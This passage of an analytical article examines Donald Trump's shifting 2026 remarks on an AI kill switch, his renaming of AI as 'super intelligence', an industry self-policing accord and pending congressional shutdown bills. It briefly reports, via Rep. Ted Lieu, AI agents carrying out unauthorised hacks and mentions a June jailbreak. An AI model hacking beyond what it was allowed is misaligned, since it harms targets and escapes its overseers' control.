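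The same day, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, who was being interviewed on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, argued that Trump had always wanted to speed AI up but now took the matter more personally. In Basu's view, Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own achievement and the safety campaign as an attempt to rob him of it.

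In one of the posts, Trump wrote that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. ABC News did not quote him naming any, but mentioned the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a security risk and the temporary ban in June. If he meant the ban, then on the same day that he called the fear of AI a hoax, he was boasting of having used something very like a kill switch. He may equally have meant the dispute over military contracts. In either case he presented the danger as coming from a company, as he had in February, and himself as the one who had dealt with it.

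### A new name for AI

On 18 September Gavin Newsom, the governor of California and a possible Democratic candidate for president, signed an order to explore an AI kill switch. He said he was acting because Trump was doing nothing about the issue, according to AFP's *California governor signs order to explore AI 'kill switch'* (2026). Newsom had a political motive for saying so. But if Trump's April answer had been widely understood as a promise, Newsom could have made the stronger charge that Trump had broken it.

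Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that American documents would call AI "super intelligence" and vowed to encourage the technology instead of reining it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). A week later he signed an executive order to replace the old term, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of an era.

On the same day, 29 September, he announced an accord with the leaders of AI companies that would include internal and external reviews of the technology. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) quotes his description of it in the headline. Two weeks earlier he had declared that a strong president was the only guardrail AI needed. He had now accepted another, though the companies would police themselves. This continued his approach from the spring, when he was willing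 to consider voluntary reporting but not licences.

In October Trump called anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" the enemy, though his order bound only government agencies (Stanciuc, *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*, 2026). On 29 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that he had said the new term would be mandatory in the United States (*Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US*, 2026). These remarks concerned the technology's name and added nothing to what he had said about stopping it.

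### Did he contradict himself?

Taken literally, the September post about guardrails contradicts the April answer, because a kill switch is a control distinct from a president. Someone who believed in April that Trump had called for government safeguards would have to conclude that he had changed his mind.

The two can be reconciled, because in April the subject was criminals and banks, and in September it was robots taking over the world. A person can think the second danger imaginary and still want protection from the first. This would also explain why his administration acted against a jailbreak in June. But it doesn't explain his April answer very well, because Bartiromo had asked about a switch for AI agents, which is mainly meant for the danger he later called a hoax. His post also dismissed "all other things bad", which probably includes bank crime.

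The remarks are more consistent if he was mainly reassuring people each time, rather than adopting a policy on kill switches and later abandoning it. He told Bartiromo's viewers that there should be a kill switch and that America was winning. In September he promised a little gear, and then offered himself as the safeguard. Each time, his message was that somebody had AI under control and that development should continue.

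The June order is the main evidence that Trump's words were more than reassurance, because his administration did shut down two models. But the Commerce Department gave a narrow technical reason for the order and lifted the controls within weeks.

### The bill after the midterm elections

Congress has done little so far. In September the Senate blocked the AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to give humans a way to shut their systems down. The bill came from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, so the idea had some support in Trump's own party, but not enough for the bill to pass.

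Lieu said in August that his bill had to pass in 2026 because AI agents were already carrying out unauthorised hacks (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). He hoped to pass it in the lame-duck session, between the November elections and the start of the new Congress, and on 9 November he told Bloomberg Government that it was "a common sense idea". In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, where it had been since July.

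Two other proposals are competing with it for the little time left. The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill, covers transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and in its original form would have barred states from adding new duties. Lieu is willing to let federal rules replace weaker state ones, but according to Broadband Breakfast he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency work out how to identify agents, monitor them and withdraw their access.

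If the kill-switch bill fails, Lieu will have to introduce it again after this Congress ends on 3 January. He will be in a better position then, because the Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November, and House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November.

They would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override him. Before the elections, he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if the Republicans lost their majority. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, suggested that Trump might have to reconsider on AI, one of the few subjects on which the parties have some common ground. The headline shows that his words on kill switches were still remembered. Supporters of the bill can quote his "There should be" to him, although almost everything he said in September helps their opponents.
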